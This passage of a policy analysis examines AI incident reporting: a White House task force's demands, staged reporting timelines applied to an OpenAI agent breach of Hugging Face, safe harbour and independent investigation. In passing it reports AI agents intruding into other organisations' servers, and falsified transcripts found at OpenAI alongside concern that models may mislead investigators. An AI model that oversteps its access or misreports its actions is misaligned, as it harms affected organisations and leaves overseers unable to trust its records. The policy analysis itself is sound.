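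GovAI's recommendation on "agent attribution" concerns reports by affected organisations, which often cannot tell whose agent they have found. Developers could send all their agents' internet traffic through addresses registered with a public body, so that anyone who noticed suspicious traffic could look up the operator. This would not be foolproof, because an agent that gets onto someone else's server can continue from there, as happened with the application at Modal. In that case, the agent's first connection would still have been traceable to OpenAI.

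### How far the White House process has got

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Five days later, Axios reported that the task force regarded reporting and fixing incidents as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It was unclear how the government would check compliance or what penalties companies might face, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said on 12 October that developers must notify the government when problems arise and that officials would not simply take companies' word for their safety work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

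At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned another vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, to build the reporting system. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force also adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Jay Clayton, the chair, said on 17 October that timely reporting was a central priority, and that the task force was considering mandatory requirements.

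On 12 November Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which doesn't describe the standards. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord on AI safety. They agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December, and have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no dates for incident reporting.

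Two months after demanding immediate disclosure, the task force does not seem to have published a form, a deadline or a penalty. As a group of advisers, it cannot create a general legal duty on its own. Its demands still carry some weight, because its members lead agencies that can investigate the companies or buy their products. Clayton said that the task force had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected. But a developer could reasonably be unsure which incidents the demand covers, and in the summer of 2026 developers tended to wait when they had such doubts.

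### Reporting in stages

A developer can rarely report an incident both quickly and completely. Under staged reporting, it first issues an early notice of what happened, whom it may have affected and what they should do now. It then adds or corrects facts in dated updates and explains the causes and repairs in a final report. EU cybersecurity law already requires staged reporting from companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice.

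The table below applies the same timetable to the Hugging Face breach, starting on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the stolen credentials to OpenAI's agents. The third column lists facts that OpenAI had, or could have found in its own records, by each date.

| Stage | Date | What the report could have contained | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | 21 July | OpenAI's responsibility; the dates of its alert and of the link to Hugging Face; the agents' message board; the use of another outside service | Responsibility on 21 July; other services on 28 July; the dates and message board on 5 August |
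| Fuller notice | 23 July | The models and their release status; the flawed software, in confidence; related alerts before July | Software and the prototype's status on 28 July; the alert of 27 June on 26 August |
| Updates | 28 and 29 July | Four accounts on four services; the discovery of another saved version from the research model's family | The accounts on 28 July; the other version on 26 August |
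| Final report | 23 August | Causes; a timeline from 20 April; the instructions to the agents; why staff let the test continue; tested repairs | 26 August, without the instructions or the reason for continuing |

OpenAI nearly met this timetable, though it was not required to. Its first post was on time, and its technical report was three days late. Staged reporting would mainly have changed what the reports contained. A form with a field for earlier alerts would have required someone to look for them in July, and a writer who answered "none known" would later have had to issue a dated correction. Staged reporting would also have put the new facts from the Black Hat talk on the official record about two weeks earlier.

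The benefit could have been greater if near misses also required an early notice. A notice about the alert of 27 June would have been due on 28 June, 11 days before the attack began on 9 July. Another would have been due on 6 July, after responders found that agents had gained administrator rights and the day before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. A small government office probably wouldn't have stepped in that quickly. But to write the notice, OpenAI would have had to bring together the responders who had recognised a message board and the leaders who didn't know about it, which might have delayed the tests.

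The effect on timing is clearer for the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so an early notice to Services Australia would have been due on 13 August, four weeks before the company's email. The main risk of early notices is that people may act on wrong information, as the email's mistake about credentials shows. Labels like those Dubach suggests would reduce that risk.

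Companies also complain that they face too many deadlines. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. The AI laws are becoming similarly fragmented, with deadlines that range from one to 15 days. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, so the number of requirements will probably grow.

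Governments' different reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but they seldom conflict. If governments accepted the same early notice, a developer that met the shortest deadline would meet them all. Different definitions are a bigger burden, because lawyers have to check each one before the developer files a report. The Frontier Model Forum worries that deadlines leave no time for thorough analysis, but this concern applies to a system that demands a complete report immediately. Staged reporting largely addresses this concern, as long as the early form is short and regulators don't punish honest errors in it.

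### Follow-up and publication

A report is of little use if the developer does not fix the problem. GovAI recommends that developers make plans to correct failures and that someone check whether they have carried them out. Aviation has a mild version of this. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order changes, but when it makes a recommendation to the US transport secretary, the secretary must say within 90 days whether the department will adopt it. An AI regulator could publish similar replies without revealing technical details, and even a statement that the company has not yet tested its repair would be informative.

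GovAI also wants the lessons of each incident to reach the whole industry. European telecoms companies have to report serious network failures, and the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes combined figures every year. It counted 170 incidents for 2020, of which about three in five resulted from system failures and only about 4% from malicious acts. A company that spent its whole security budget on keeping out attackers would have learned from these figures that it was neglecting the more common problem. Frontier developers would need more detail, because there are so few of them that they would learn little from yearly totals.

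There is evidence that publication can also help ordinary people. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches had reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, and a data breach differs from an incident involving an AI agent on a company's server, but in both cases people can protect themselves only if they know what has happened.

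Incident reports could show attackers where developers are weak. Even confidential reports carry some risk, because the office that collects them becomes a target. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. A collection of reports on unfixed weaknesses at every frontier developer would be at least as attractive to attackers.

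These risks justify leaving attack methods out of the early notice and deleting or sealing them once they are no longer needed, but they do not justify withholding other information about the incident.

Matias and Zhang argue that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents. OpenAI warned that its September reports were not evidence of how often its models misbehave.

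### What safe harbour protects

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbour to address developers' reluctance to disclose. Safe harbour limits how others may use a report, which reduces developers' fear that plaintiffs or prosecutors will use a candid one against them. The paper also suggests a kind of bond, which developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

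The protection can be narrow or broad:

- Under limited use, a regulator may not use the report itself as evidence against the company, but may act on the same facts if it learns them another way.
- Protection from lawsuits keeps the report away from private plaintiffs too.
- Immunity removes the penalty for the incident.

The FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The 2022 US law on critical infrastructure would protect companies' cyber incident reports from use in lawsuits, but not the underlying records. Australia's Cyber Security Act of 2024 grew out of a plan for a "no fault, no liability" duty to report ransomware. The Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix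 B Status of Horizon 1 Initiatives* lists that plan as delivered. The Act created a duty to report ransom payments and limits how the government can use the reports.

Those laws mostly protect victims. A hospital that reports a ransomware attack has suffered a crime, so using the report against it seems harsh. In most of the 2026 incidents, however, the developer's agent was the intruder, so protecting the developer partly disadvantages the organisation it harmed.

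Suppose Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to pay for its repairs. The alert of 27 June would be important evidence because it suggests that OpenAI had a warning and continued. A rule that protected only the report would still let Hugging Face demand the original alert from OpenAI's records, if it knew the alert existed. But a rule that protected every fact in the report would let OpenAI shield its most damaging evidence by reporting it. Everyone would benefit from the greater candour, but a few victims would lose access to evidence they needed. A small victim, such as a volunteer-run wiki, would be worst off because it could not afford to reconstruct the evidence some other way.

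A fair compromise would protect the report but not the logs, emails or staff testimony behind it. The developer would lose the protection if it missed the deadline, concealed a fact it knew or failed to tell the affected organisation what had happened. Some legal risk would remain, and some developers would report less candidly than they would with full immunity. But reporting an incident should not allow a developer to make its victims pay for the damage it caused.

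Nobody knows how much more developers would disclose under such protection. Limited use restrains regulators, but some developers may be more afraid of private lawsuits or investors. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock market listing in October, so it now has to consider what its investors could prove. GovAI's proposal to test safe harbour in a pilot therefore makes sense. To see whether protected companies disclosed more, officials could compare the reports with what outside investigators later find.

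Australia has not settled whether its bill will include protections like the existing limited-use rules. The Rapid Review's fourth recommendation is to explore such protections, and the review also suggests considering criminal law reform for serious misconduct. In a letter of 12 October, a parliamentary committee had recommended extending the limited-use rules, but the prime minister's announcement did not mention them, according to Piper Alderman. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, so the protections may still appear in the bill.

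In the United States, accounts differ on who would get liability relief. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Bloomberg's source said after the task force's November meeting that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Reuters' report, carried by CNA, refers to operators of critical infrastructure, which fits Geller's account better.

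Relief for a bank that AI agents have attacked resembles the existing protection for victims, but relief for the developer of those agents would be hard to reconcile with Clayton's statement in October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was also due to expire in December, so the government could create a new protection while an older one lapsed.

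### Who investigates

GovAI recommends independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, but no existing reporting law guarantees them. The Australian plan would require developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. This is useful before release, but it would not necessarily explain the human causes of an incident, such as why staff ignored an alert.

Kupor suggested that outside auditors could report to a company's board while the government kept the power to verify compliance. Such auditors would check whether controls exist and work as described, but they would not replace incident investigators, who start from a failure and trace its causes, including any decisions by the people who hired the auditors. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest, which would be particularly relevant here because the companies would choose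 and pay the auditors.

Australia could start with its Cyber Incident Review Board, which the 2024 Act created to study major cyber incidents without assigning blame. Using it for AI incidents would avoid setting up another body, though its members would need access to agents' transcripts and to people who can interpret them. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. The falsified transcripts METR found at OpenAI support this concern.

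GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, so that investigators have the evidence they need. Developers would have to keep these records for a long time, because incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, when records kept for a year would still have been available but records kept for only 90 days would have been deleted.

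Keeping the records would not be very expensive for a frontier developer. At a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 50 petabytes that OpenAI was reviewing in October would cost about $1 million a month, roughly what the company spent on two days of searching. Privacy is a stronger objection, since logs from public products contain customers' conversations. The rule could start with training and testing, which produced most of the incidents and involve much less customer data.
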